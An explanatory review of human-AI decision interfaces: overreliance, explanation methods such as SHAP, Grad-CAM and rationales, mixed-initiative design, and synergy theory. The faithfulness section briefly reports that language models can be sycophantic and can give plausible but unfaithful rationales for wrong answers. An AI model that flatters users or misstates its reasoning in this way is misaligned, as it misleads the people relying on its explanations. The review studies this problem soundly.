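# Human-AI collaboration interfaces and the role of explanations in accepting, modifying or rejecting AI suggestions

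## The choice to accept, modify or reject, and the kinds of explanation

In many forms of human-AI collaboration, an AI system makes a suggestion and a person decides whether to accept, modify or reject it. The suggestion may be a prediction (such as a diagnosis), a draft of a text, or an action proposed by an agent, which is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser to carry out a task in many steps. The interface determines whether the person sees the suggestion alone or with an explanation. Designers have hoped that explanations would help people tell good suggestions from bad ones, and researchers in computer science, psychology and economics have spent years testing whether they do.

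*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a platform at a large academic health system for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, on CT scans. The condition kills more than 30% of untreated patients but fewer than 10% of those who are treated. The software checks every scan ordered for a suspected clot as it enters the radiologists' queue, and its output is yes or no. If the output is yes, the software moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key slice (one of the hundreds of cross-sections in the scan) and a heat map over the suspicious region. If it is no, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey indicator, which is also a suggestion but is easy to overlook.

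Suppose the orange alert comes up for a 62-year-old woman with sudden shortness of breath. The radiologist opens the scan and looks for a dark gap inside an artery that contrast dye should have turned uniformly white. If the gap is there, the radiologist accepts the suggestion and reports an embolism, and the patient gets blood thinners. If the highlighted patch is something else, the radiologist rejects the suggestion. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced a similar product's false alarms to veins running beside arteries, a small lymph node, points where arteries branch, and artefacts from breathing or blood flow.

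How much a user can modify a suggestion depends on its form. A yes-or-no alert leaves nothing to edit, though a radiologist who agrees with it still has to supply the details it leaves out. The radiologists' reports used in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) record where in the arterial tree a clot lies and whether it is fresh or old. The product that Zhang and colleagues examined outlines each suspected clot in colour and lists its location and volume, so a radiologist can keep some marks and discount others. A user can change a draft letter as much as they like, but a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an agent's next action, is again close to a yes-or-no question.

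### Four outcomes

A suggestion can be right or wrong, and the person can accept it or override it (decide against it), so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The radiologist accepts the alert | The radiologist overrides the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **The alert is right** | Appropriate reliance: the patient gets treatment for a real clot | Underreliance: a real clot goes untreated |
| **The alert is wrong** | Overreliance: a patient without a clot gets blood thinners | Appropriate reliance: the false alarm goes no further |

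Overreliance is accepting a wrong suggestion, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance covers both accepting right suggestions and overriding wrong ones. The same definitions apply to the grey indicator, but the medical consequences are reversed. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "no" overrelies on the AI and misses a clot. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system failed to flag, can produce either kind of overreliance. Terms vary between papers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, uses "correct adherence", "detrimental override", "detrimental adherence" and "corrective override" for the four cells. A modified suggestion has to be split into parts to fit the table, because the radiologist may rightly accept that there is a clot and rightly override the software on where it lies.

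Counting how often people accept a right suggestion or override a wrong one can mislead. If an AI is right in 75% of cases, someone who accepts everything without looking scores 75% for appropriate reliance. It is more informative to measure the share of right suggestions that a person accepts separately from the share of wrong ones that the person overrides. Someone who accepts 80% of suggestions at random will accept about 80% of the right ones and override about 20% of the wrong ones. The two rates add up to about 100% for anyone who accepts suggestions at random, whatever share they accept. Only a sum clearly above 100% is a sign that the person can tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

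Agreement with an AI suggestion is also weaker evidence of reliance than it looks. A radiologist who would have spotted a clot unaided agrees with the AI's alert without relying on it. Many experimenters therefore ask participants for their own answer first, then show the suggestion, then ask for a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two measures that this design makes possible. The "switch fraction" is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move toward the AI's answer on a continuous scale.

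Reliance is behaviour, specifically how far a person's decisions follow the AI's suggestions. Trust is an attitude toward the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A radiologist with serious doubts about the software may accept its alerts at the end of a long night, while one who trusts it may still check every alert. A survey showing that an explanation raised trust is therefore no evidence that it improved decisions.

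The last two terms describe how well the person and the AI do together. Augmentation means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) calls this complementarity. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, the AI gets 90 right, and the radiologist with the AI gets 86. This is augmentation without synergy, because the AI alone would have made fewer errors. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, the person can achieve augmentation just by accepting more of its suggestions, without judging them. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the person has to override some of the AI's mistakes without rejecting too many of its right answers.

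### Seven explanations of one patient

The hospital platform explains its alerts only with the key slice and a heat map. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys over 100 papers and catalogues many other forms of explanation. Most of them could accompany a suggestion about the same patient, if a suitable type of AI produced it.

A feature attribution shows how much each input contributed to a prediction. It suits a model that works from a list of numbers, like the one in *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model for risk stratification*, which estimates the risk of an embolism from age and blood tests. That model's developers used SHAP, a method based on a game theory rule for dividing credit among players (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). SHAP starts from the average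 prediction, adds the patient's values one at a time, and records how far each one moves the prediction. The size of each change depends on the order in which the values are added, so SHAP averages the changes over all possible orders.

Say the average risk score is 10. It rises to 15 given only the woman's age, to 30 given only her level of fibrin fragments (which the body releases as it breaks down a clot), and to 45 given both. Age adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 10. The fragments add 20 or 30, so their share is 25. The shares sum to the 35 points that separate her score from the average score. A doctor could use them to check whether the score rests on sensible evidence or on, for example, a mistyped laboratory value.

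These numbers look more objective than they are. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For instance, someone has to decide what it means for the model not to "have" the patient's age, and different decisions give different shares. Two methods can rank the same patient's inputs differently. Attributions also do not normally show causes. A large share for fibrin fragments does not mean that lowering them would make the patient safer.

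The heat map is a feature attribution for regions of an image. One widely used method is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image some visual pattern occurs. For each grid, Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score for "clot" would change with the value in each cell, and averages the results to get the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero, because they tend to belong to other answers. The result, enlarged to the size of the scan, is a blurry patch. The radiologist can check whether the patch is on an artery at all, but it doesn't show why the model took that spot for a clot.

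Showing similar past cases builds on doctors' habit of comparing new cases with earlier ones. The model converts the new scan into a list of numbers, and the software finds the earlier scans with the most similar lists and shows them with their known diagnoses. The radiologist can judge whether the resemblance is real. If the earlier scans look nothing like the new one, or several of those patients turned out to have no clot, the radiologist has reason to doubt the suggestion.

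A counterfactual explanation shows why the model did not give a different answer. An algorithm searches for a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, it might find that the model would have rated a patient as low risk if the fibrin level had been lower by a certain amount. A doctor can then see how close the patient was to a low-risk rating and which value the rating depends on. If the difference is smaller than the error of the laboratory test, repeating the test makes sense.

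The confidence score is the simplest of the seven to display. A classifier usually computes a probability for each possible answer, and the interface can print it beside the suggestion. Lai and colleagues classify this as information about uncertainty, separate from explanations, but it also helps users decide whether to accept, modify or reject a suggestion. A radiologist who sees a low score, for example, should recheck the scan. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the alerts marked 90% are right, and some deep networks tend to produce scores that are too high. A confidence score also doesn't show where an error might be.

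A rationale gives the reason for a suggestion in ordinary language, such as "There is a filling defect in the right lower lobe artery, and the right side of the heart is enlarged." A language model can write one along with its answer, though in some experiments human experts wrote them. The radiologist can check each claim against the image, which takes time but requires no knowledge of how the model works.

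Reasoning traces, which arrived with language models, are the step-by-step text a model writes before giving its answer. For this patient, the trace might contain a comparison of the widths of the two heart chambers, a check that rules out the dark area being a vein, and the conclusion that there is a clot. A reader can look for the step that went wrong, such as a misread measurement near the start. But traces can be long, and a busy radiologist may find it quicker to read the scan.

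### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these uses except the direct check against the scan assume that the explanation accurately describes the model. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, or how closely it matches human reasoning. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. If the model mistook a vein for an artery and the heat map highlights the vein, the explanation is faithful even though the suggestion is wrong, and the radiologist is well placed to catch the mistake.

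An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, an early demonstration of this problem, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned parameters of image models with random ones and redrew the heat maps. A map that reflects what a model has learned should change a great deal when that learning is removed. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but those of some other methods hardly did. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture, which looks right to a viewer because objects have edges. The researchers also shuffled the labels in the training data. They argued that if an explanation stayed the same when a model was trained on random diagnoses for CT scans, it could not have explained anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

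With language models the gap has other causes. Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons for doubting rationales. The model has no access to the internal process behind its answer, and it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. Asking for an explanation can itself alter the decision. And models are prone to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and to invention, so a wrong answer can come with a coherent justification. If the referral note for our patient mentioned an earlier embolism, and this phrase alone tipped the model toward "clot", its rationale could still cite a filling defect, because radiology reports discuss filling defects. Reasoning traces raise the same doubt, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) frames as whether the written steps capture the model's internal decision-making.

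Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from these proxies can vary across tasks and models. One proxy is to delete the words an explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. Another is to test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on a different input. Using the second proxy, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations of themselves carry information about their behaviour.

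How much an unfaithful rationale matters depends on what the user does with it. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating rationales as arguments to evaluate. A radiologist who checks the scan for the filling defect benefits from the rationale even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its suggestion. But if the radiologist accepts the suggestion because they take the rationale as evidence that the model examined the artery, they still don't know whether it did.

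### Four kinds of study

Research on these questions comes in four kinds, including design guidelines and theoretical work. Design guidelines summarise what designers and researchers have learned about usable AI products, but an interface can follow every guideline without improving decisions. Theoretical work derives the conditions under which an explanation could improve a decision. Its conclusions hold for the idealised decision-makers it assumes, and real radiologists may differ from them.

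Controlled experiments randomly assign people to different interfaces, so they can show that the interface caused a difference, but their weakness is realism. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and about a third simulated the AI. Lai and colleagues found tasks as remote from practice as recommending medicine to aliens. Such tasks need no expertise and give the experimenter control, but it is unclear whether the findings carry over to judges or doctors working on real cases.

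Records of systems in use are more realistic than experiments, but it is harder to infer causes from them. If radiologists override fewer alerts over time, they may have learned when the AI is right, or they may have developed automation bias; Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their hospital data are consistent with both. The records also often lack the correct answer. Mansuri and colleagues used the radiologists' own reports as the correct answer, which is common and practical. But if a radiologist saw a false alert before writing the report and went along with it, this method counts the AI as correct.

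## Usable interfaces: design guidelines and user studies

Traditional usability advice is to make software behave consistently and prevent errors, but both are difficult with AI. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, point out that an autocomplete feature may suggest different words for the same text after an update, and that errors are common in AI products. A usable interface therefore has to allow for wrong suggestions. The user should be able to see what the system is suggesting, ignore it easily, correct it if it is partly right, and undo it after accepting it by mistake.

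When an email program finds "Lunch on Thursday?" in a message and offers to create an appointment, the user should see the proposed day and time before anything goes into the calendar, be able to close the offer with one keystroke or change Thursday to Friday, and be able to delete the appointment later. These features make a wrong suggestion easier to override, but they don't help the user notice that it is wrong.

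### When to act, ask or stay silent

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed twelve principles for interfaces in which either the user or the software can start an action. Horvitz tried them out in LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook. When the user opens a message, LookOut estimates the probability that they will want to schedule something. If it acts on this estimate, it searches the text for a date and time, opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment, which the user can edit before saving.

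Several of the principles limit the harm from a wrong guess. Users should be able to start or stop the service quickly and decline it with almost no effort. In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asks whether the user wants an appointment, waits, and disappears with an apologetic gesture if nobody answers. The software should also do less when it is less certain. If LookOut can't find a specific day in the message, it shows the relevant week instead of guessing, so the user has no wrong appointment to undo.

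Another principle is to weigh costs and benefits before acting, and Horvitz turns it into a rule. The designer gives each possible outcome a utility, a score between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. Suppose the scores for LookOut are these:

| | The user wants an appointment | The user does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| **LookOut opens the calendar** | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **LookOut asks first** | 0.8 | 0.8 |
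| **LookOut does nothing** | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Doing nothing still scores 0.6 when the user wants an appointment, because they can create one by hand. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two scores, weighted by how likely each situation is. If LookOut puts the probability that the user wants an appointment at 60%, the calculation is:

- Open the calendar: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68
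- Ask first: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.80
- Do nothing: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.76

LookOut should therefore ask. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities shows that it should do nothing below 50%, ask between 50% and 75%, and open the calendar above 75%.

If asking were impossible, there would be a single threshold, p*, between doing nothing and acting. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives

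p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

where the harm is what the user loses when the software acts needlessly (1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8) and the benefit is what they gain when it acts as they wish (1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4). Here p* is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 67%.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar is worse for someone deep in another task. If its score drops from 0.2 to 0, LookOut should open the calendar only when the probability that the user wants it is above 80%. Having to create the appointment by hand is worse for a user in a hurry. If that score drops from 0.6 to 0.4, LookOut should start asking at about 33%. Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before turning to the calendar. They took longer with longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delays its offer accordingly.

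The rule needs a well-calibrated probability and sensible scores. Users can change LookOut's default scores or set the two thresholds directly. But the probability covers only whether the user wants an appointment. LookOut can be right about that and still pick the wrong date, so the user has to check the draft. Horvitz's paper also doesn't compare people scheduling with and without LookOut, so although it gives reasons for the design, it has no evidence that the design led to better decisions.

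### Eighteen guidelines

Twenty years later, Amershi and colleagues, including Horvitz, collected 168 design recommendations from companies' guidelines and products, press articles and research papers. Three team members sorted these into 35 concepts and dropped the ones that were too vague (such as "build trust"), too specific, or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then spent an hour each looking for examples of these in AI products, and the team merged, split and cut guidelines until it had 18.

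Five of these concern what happens when the AI is wrong. The examples come from practitioners who took part in the next stage.

| Guideline | An example from a product |
|---|---|
| 7. Support efficient invocation | A voice assistant starts when the user says its wake word |
| 8. Support efficient dismissal | An online shop puts its recommendations low on the page, where shoppers can scroll past them |
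| 9. Support efficient correction | A voice assistant displays the reminder it has just created, with a "Tap to Edit" label |
| 10. Scope services when in doubt | A phone keyboard offers three or four words instead of inserting one |
| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | A navigation app notes that it chose the fastest route |

Guideline 9 also covers recovery from mistakes, which includes undo.

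In that stage, 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners examined 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories such as email, navigation and music recommendation. Each person took one product and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the team had 785 responses: 313 where the product followed a guideline, 277 where it broke one, 89 in between, and 106 where the participant judged that a guideline did not apply. Finally, eleven other experts compared old and new wordings of nine guidelines and preferred the new wording for eight.

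Guideline 11, on explanation, was among the most frequently broken, and few participants thought it irrelevant to their product. Some found no explanation, while others found one that gave little information. For example, a navigation app labeled a route the "best" without giving its criteria.

This kind of expert judgement can show that a set of guidelines is understandable and helps identify real problems in many kinds of product. It can also reveal missing features with little effort. But inspectors differ in how much they notice. One participant thought social bias could not arise in a navigation app, while another noticed that an app in the same category was designed as if everyone walks at a healthy person's pace.

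Inspection also leaves out whatever isn't visible on the screen. Amershi and colleagues excluded Horvitz's principle of weighing costs and benefits because it governs the model behind the interface. For the same reason, an inspector can confirm that an explanation exists but not that it is faithful. A navigation app that displays "fastest route" follows guideline 11 even if the route is slow, and the note may make drivers more willing to take it. Testing whether it does would require watching drivers choose between good and bad routes.

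The guidelines are still in use. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* website offers design patterns for each one and a workbook to help teams decide which to apply. Newer proposals have often been tested less. *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on human-AI interaction and found that much of it proposed theoretical solutions, and that only a handful of studies let users change how the AI worked. *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (Bhatt and Mayer, 2026) proposes that users should be able to accept, reject or modify suggestions at any time, and that each suggestion should appear with an explanation. In one scenario, a warehouse robot shows which words and glances it acted on. Bhatt and Mayer say that they have built no system and run no user study, and that they don't know whether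 such explanations would help or hinder people under time pressure.

### Help on request or unprompted

Horvitz's rule assumes that an unwanted question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested how people react to both. They asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation. In one version the worker asks ChatGPT for help, and in another ChatGPT pops up and offers it. Participants then rated how much the helper made them doubt their own competence (self-threat) and how willing they would be to accept the help. The unprompted offer raised average self-threat from 2.37 to 2.70, and willingness to accept was lower (4.91, compared with 5.43 when the worker asked). An unprompted offer from a human colleague raised self-threat more, from 1.83 to 2.83.

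A second experiment with 571 workers compared requested help with two unprompted kinds: an offer that the worker had to accept first, and a finished draft. Self-threat was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft, and the last two did not differ significantly. If an unwanted question were as unwelcome as an unwanted action, so that both scored 0.2 in the LookOut example, asking would never be the best choice under Horvitz's rule. But self-threat is only one drawback of unwanted help, and an unwanted action can also leave the user with work to undo. The participants were also responding to a few lines of text about an imaginary presentation, and may behave differently with a tool they use every day.

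Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, observed fifteen professional programmers doing real work for five days with an assistant that offered unprompted advice on code quality, 229 times in all. The programmers opened 52% of the offers that came just after a commit, when a programmer saves a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, for example just after they had declined an AI edit. This fits Horvitz's advice to wait until the user can spare the attention.

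Programmers also interpreted well-timed unprompted suggestions faster than replies they had requested (45 seconds versus 101), possibly because the advice arrived while the code was fresh in their minds. But the problems were not matched across the two conditions, and programmers may have saved their harder questions for the requests. Opening a suggestion or understanding it quickly also does not show that the advice was good.

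What the assistant says when it interrupts also matters. In a study of *ProAgent* (2025), a daily-life assistant that uses sensor data, 20 participants found a system less useful when it asked whether they needed help than when it gave them the information directly. This counts against the "ask" option for low-stakes information, where reading the answer takes no longer than reading the question.

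Writers' reactions to unprompted suggestions vary more. In the diary study *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), participants rated them an average of 8.11 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.85 for timeliness. The suggestions appeared at the edge of the screen and faded, which made them easy to ignore. In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), some writers welcomed unprompted ideas and others found them intrusive. One felt that "my territory was invaded", yet liked suggestions about phrasing. The researchers also propose that unrequested suggestions are easier to discard because the writer has put no effort into a prompt. If so, they might lead to less overreliance, but that is still a hypothesis.

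### Preview before commitment

A preview lets the user inspect a suggestion before it takes effect, while undo lets them reverse it afterwards. Undo is enough for a reworded sentence in a draft, but a preview matters more for an email, because undo is little use once the email has reached the wrong people. Harari and Amir recommend easy undo and a way to postpone unprompted help, but they tested neither.

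Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026, *Who Owns the Text?*) built an editor that shows a suggestion of at most one sentence, in grey at the cursor, when the writer clicks a button. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion and turns it black, and the writer can ignore it by continuing to type. In the study, 176 people wrote an email without AI, then a proposal and a cover letter with it, in varying order. With AI, they reported a workload about 0.9 points lower but felt less ownership of the text. Rated quality was broadly similar. Some of the difference in workload may come from the type of document, since only the email was written without AI. Every AI suggestion also came with a preview, so the study can't separate the effect of previewing from the effect of having help.

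Berengueres (2025), in *Preview, Accept or Discard?*, examined how previewing a predicted click affects pointer movement and speed. The system predicts which button the user wants to click. Holding down two keys draws a line to the predicted button, and the space bar switches to the next candidate. Releasing both keys together accepts the prediction, and releasing them one after the other discards it. Thirteen people tried this on a mock email program and eight others used a trackpad. The previews saved about 600 pixels of pointer movement per click, with no clear difference in speed.

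In a follow-up with 26 people on a standard pointing test, the right target was always among the top three predictions. When it ranked first 95% of the time, people performed slightly better than with a trackpad (4.8 bits per second against 4.2, on a measure that combines speed and difficulty). When it ranked first only a third of the time, they scored 2.7. Berengueres concludes that checking a prediction can take as much effort as pointing. Any preview should likewise save effort only if checking the suggestion is easier than doing the task. Since the right target was always on the list, the experiment does not show whether people would notice if all the predictions were wrong.

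### Conversation or graphical display

A manager who wants to know why a machine is using too much power can search through charts on a dashboard or ask a chatbot. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries one of these two tools, both of which used the same simulated factory data. Each manager did three tasks, which ranged from finding the day with the lowest consumption to solving a problem that required combining many pieces of information. The researchers scored the answers against a known solution, timed the managers, and measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

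| Task | Score with chatbot | Score with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Overall, chatbot users reported a lower workload, but their scores (76% against 73%) and times did not differ reliably from those of dashboard users. The chatbot was clearly faster only on the easy task. Its accuracy advantage shrank between the easy and hard tasks. Dashboard users scored higher on the hard task, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view for comparison, while a chatbot user has to remember earlier answers and can't easily see what they are based on. Practice with the dashboard may also have contributed, because everyone did the tasks in the same order. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o,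 which newer models have long surpassed, so a current one might do better on the hard task.

People can find an interface easy to use and still perform poorly with it, so perceived ease is not enough to judge it by. Even on the hard task, managers using the chatbot reported less workload than those using the dashboard, yet they scored less than half of the available points. They were no more willing than dashboard users to base a decision on the tool alone, but they were more willing to use it for a decision after checking with another analytical tool.

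### Why ease of use is not enough

Speed, workload and satisfaction can all improve because people have stopped checking the AI's suggestions. Suppose an AI makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right. One user accepts each after a three-second glance, finishes in five minutes and gets 80 right answers. Another spends 30 seconds on each, overrides 15 of the 20 wrong suggestions and mistakenly overrides 5 of the right ones. If overriding a wrong suggestion always leads to the right answer, this user gets 90 right answers but needs 50 minutes. An interface that encouraged the first way of working would score better on speed and probably on workload, and its users might well be more satisfied. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see or accept a suggestion, gives up some of this ease by design.

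Reducing effort is still useful if the decisions are just as good, and for a playlist or a first draft it may be what matters most. But to show that an interface improves decisions, a study needs tasks with known answers and some wrong AI suggestions.

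## Theory: when an explanation can improve a decision

When a task has only two possible answers, such as clot or no clot, an explanation can improve the decision only by changing whether the person accepts the AI's suggestion. Whether that change is enough for synergy depends on the AI's accuracy.

### The condition for synergy

Let the AI be right with probability a. The person accepts a right suggestion with probability p and overrides a wrong one with probability q. With two options, overriding a wrong suggestion always gives the right answer. The final decision is therefore right if the AI is right and the person accepts (probability ap), or if the AI is wrong and the person overrides (probability (1 − a)q):

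joint accuracy = ap + (1 − a)q

The AI alone has accuracy a, so the person improves on it only if ap + (1 − a)q > a. Subtracting ap from both sides gives (1 − a)q > a(1 − p). In other words, the person has to correct more errors than they introduce. Rearranging gives

q / (1 − p) > a / (1 − a)

The left side is how many times as likely the person is to override a wrong suggestion as a right one. The right side is the odds that the AI is right. At 80% accuracy the odds are 4 to 1, so the person must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong suggestion as a right one. At 95% accuracy, they must be more than nineteen times as likely.

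Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 scans. A radiologist who accepts 95% of its right suggestions and overrides 30% of its wrong ones keeps 76 right answers and corrects 6 errors, for a joint accuracy of 82%. If the radiologist accepts only 90% of the right suggestions, they keep 72 right answers and still correct 6 errors, so joint accuracy falls to 78%. This is worse than the AI alone, even though the radiologist is three times as likely to override a wrong suggestion as a right one. An explanation that makes people slightly more sceptical of every suggestion can therefore turn a gain over the AI alone into a loss.

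Full synergy also means beating the person alone, but if the AI is the more accurate of the two, the condition above is enough.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives two limits on the benefit of overriding an AI. People who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones override both at the same rate, so they can never beat an AI that is right more than half the time. Overriding too often also does more harm than good, even for someone who catches every error. An AI with 90% accuracy makes ten errors in 100 cases, so a person who overrides more than 20 suggestions must reject more than ten right ones. With a 70% accurate AI, the limit is 60 overrides.

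An explanation can also raise accuracy without helping people judge suggestions. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept half of its suggestions at random, which gives 50% accuracy. With one explanation, people accept only 30% of suggestions, all of them correct. With another, they accept 90% and mistakenly override the other 10%, all of which are correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but in the second it rises only because people defer more. Readers can't distinguish these effects when an experiment reports accuracy without p and q.

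With more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong suggestion must still find the right answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time. Two users, Avery and Blake, can both tell perfectly when it is right, but Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake only 50%. With the AI, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%. If r is the chance of finding the right answer after overriding a wrong suggestion, then qr replaces q in the condition. For an 80% accurate AI and r = 0.5, the person must be more than eight times as likely to override a wrong suggestion as a right one.

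### An ideal decision-maker as the benchmark

Judging reliance by how each case turned out can be unfair. Suppose a bank receives two identical loan applications and the AI recommends approving both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, a loan officer who approves both has relied on the AI appropriately once and overrelied once, although the applications were the same. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to ask whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what was known at the time.

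*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure reliance. It compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between two recommendations, the person's own first answer and the AI's suggestion. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each recommendation is to be right in each kind of case, but doesn't know the right answer.

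Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 scans, some of them blurred because the patient moved:

| | Number of scans | AI is right | Radiologist's first answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharp scans** | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| **Blurred scans** | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Always following the AI gives 64 right answers, and never following it gives 36. The better of these, 64, is the "rational baseline". The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp scans and the radiologist on blurred ones, and gets 84 right, the "rational benchmark". Using both recommendations can therefore add at most 20 right answers to the baseline.

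Now suppose the radiologist follows the AI on 50 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones, and gets 66 right on average, 18 short of the benchmark. The framework splits this shortfall into two parts. The radiologist follows the AI 70 times, while the ideal decision-maker does so 60 times. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 70 times would choose all the sharp scans and ten blurred ones, and would get 79 right on average. So 5 of the 18 lost answers come from following the AI too often ("reliance loss"), and the other 13 come from following it on the wrong scans ("discrimination loss"). These losses are 25% and 65% of the possible gain of 20.

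If people rely on the AI too much or too little overall, telling them how accurate it is may help. If they follow it in the wrong cases, they need to know where it fails, for instance on blurred scans.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from earlier experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations did not improve their results, and the experimenters suspected overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much more accurate than they were that even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on it, so no explanation could have produced much synergy.

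The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text, because there are no repeated cases from which to learn how often the AI is right. Treating the observed data as the true distribution in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the correct answer to every case, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this upper bound for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a lower bound, which supported the same conclusions.

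The two losses also don't have neatly separate remedies. In the hotel review data, participants who learned the AI's overall accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw heat maps, but less discrimination loss. This is surprising because a single accuracy figure doesn't directly show which suggestions are wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. Their framework assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit a price estimate, where a person can settle on a figure in between.

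### What an explanation adds

The ideal decision-maker has no use for most explanations. Software computes a heat map from the scan and the model, so the map contains no evidence about the patient that wasn't already in the scan. Guo and colleagues call such an explanation a "garbling" of the inputs and the AI's suggestion, a term from information theory for a signal that someone could produce from another signal without knowing the truth. For someone who already has the inputs and the suggestion, and knows how both relate to the truth,

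P(truth | inputs, suggestion, explanation) = P(truth | inputs, suggestion)

The explanation leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so the best decision stays the same.

Explanations can help real people use information they already have. Someone who could add instantly wouldn't need the total on a restaurant bill that lists every price, but most diners are glad to have it. Similarly, a radiologist with hundreds of slices to read may miss a small clot until a heat map draws attention to it. People also don't know which kinds of cases an AI tends to get wrong, and similar past cases with known diagnoses could show them.

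The mathematical argument applies only to inputs the person already has. If the AI has read ten years of medical records that the radiologist has not opened, a rationale that mentions an earlier clot is new evidence. It follows that an explanation can help only by filling a gap in what the person has seen, knows or has time to work out.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science can likewise take extremely long to solve, even though a proposed solution is quick to check. In terms of the synergy condition,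 checking the route raises q without lowering p.

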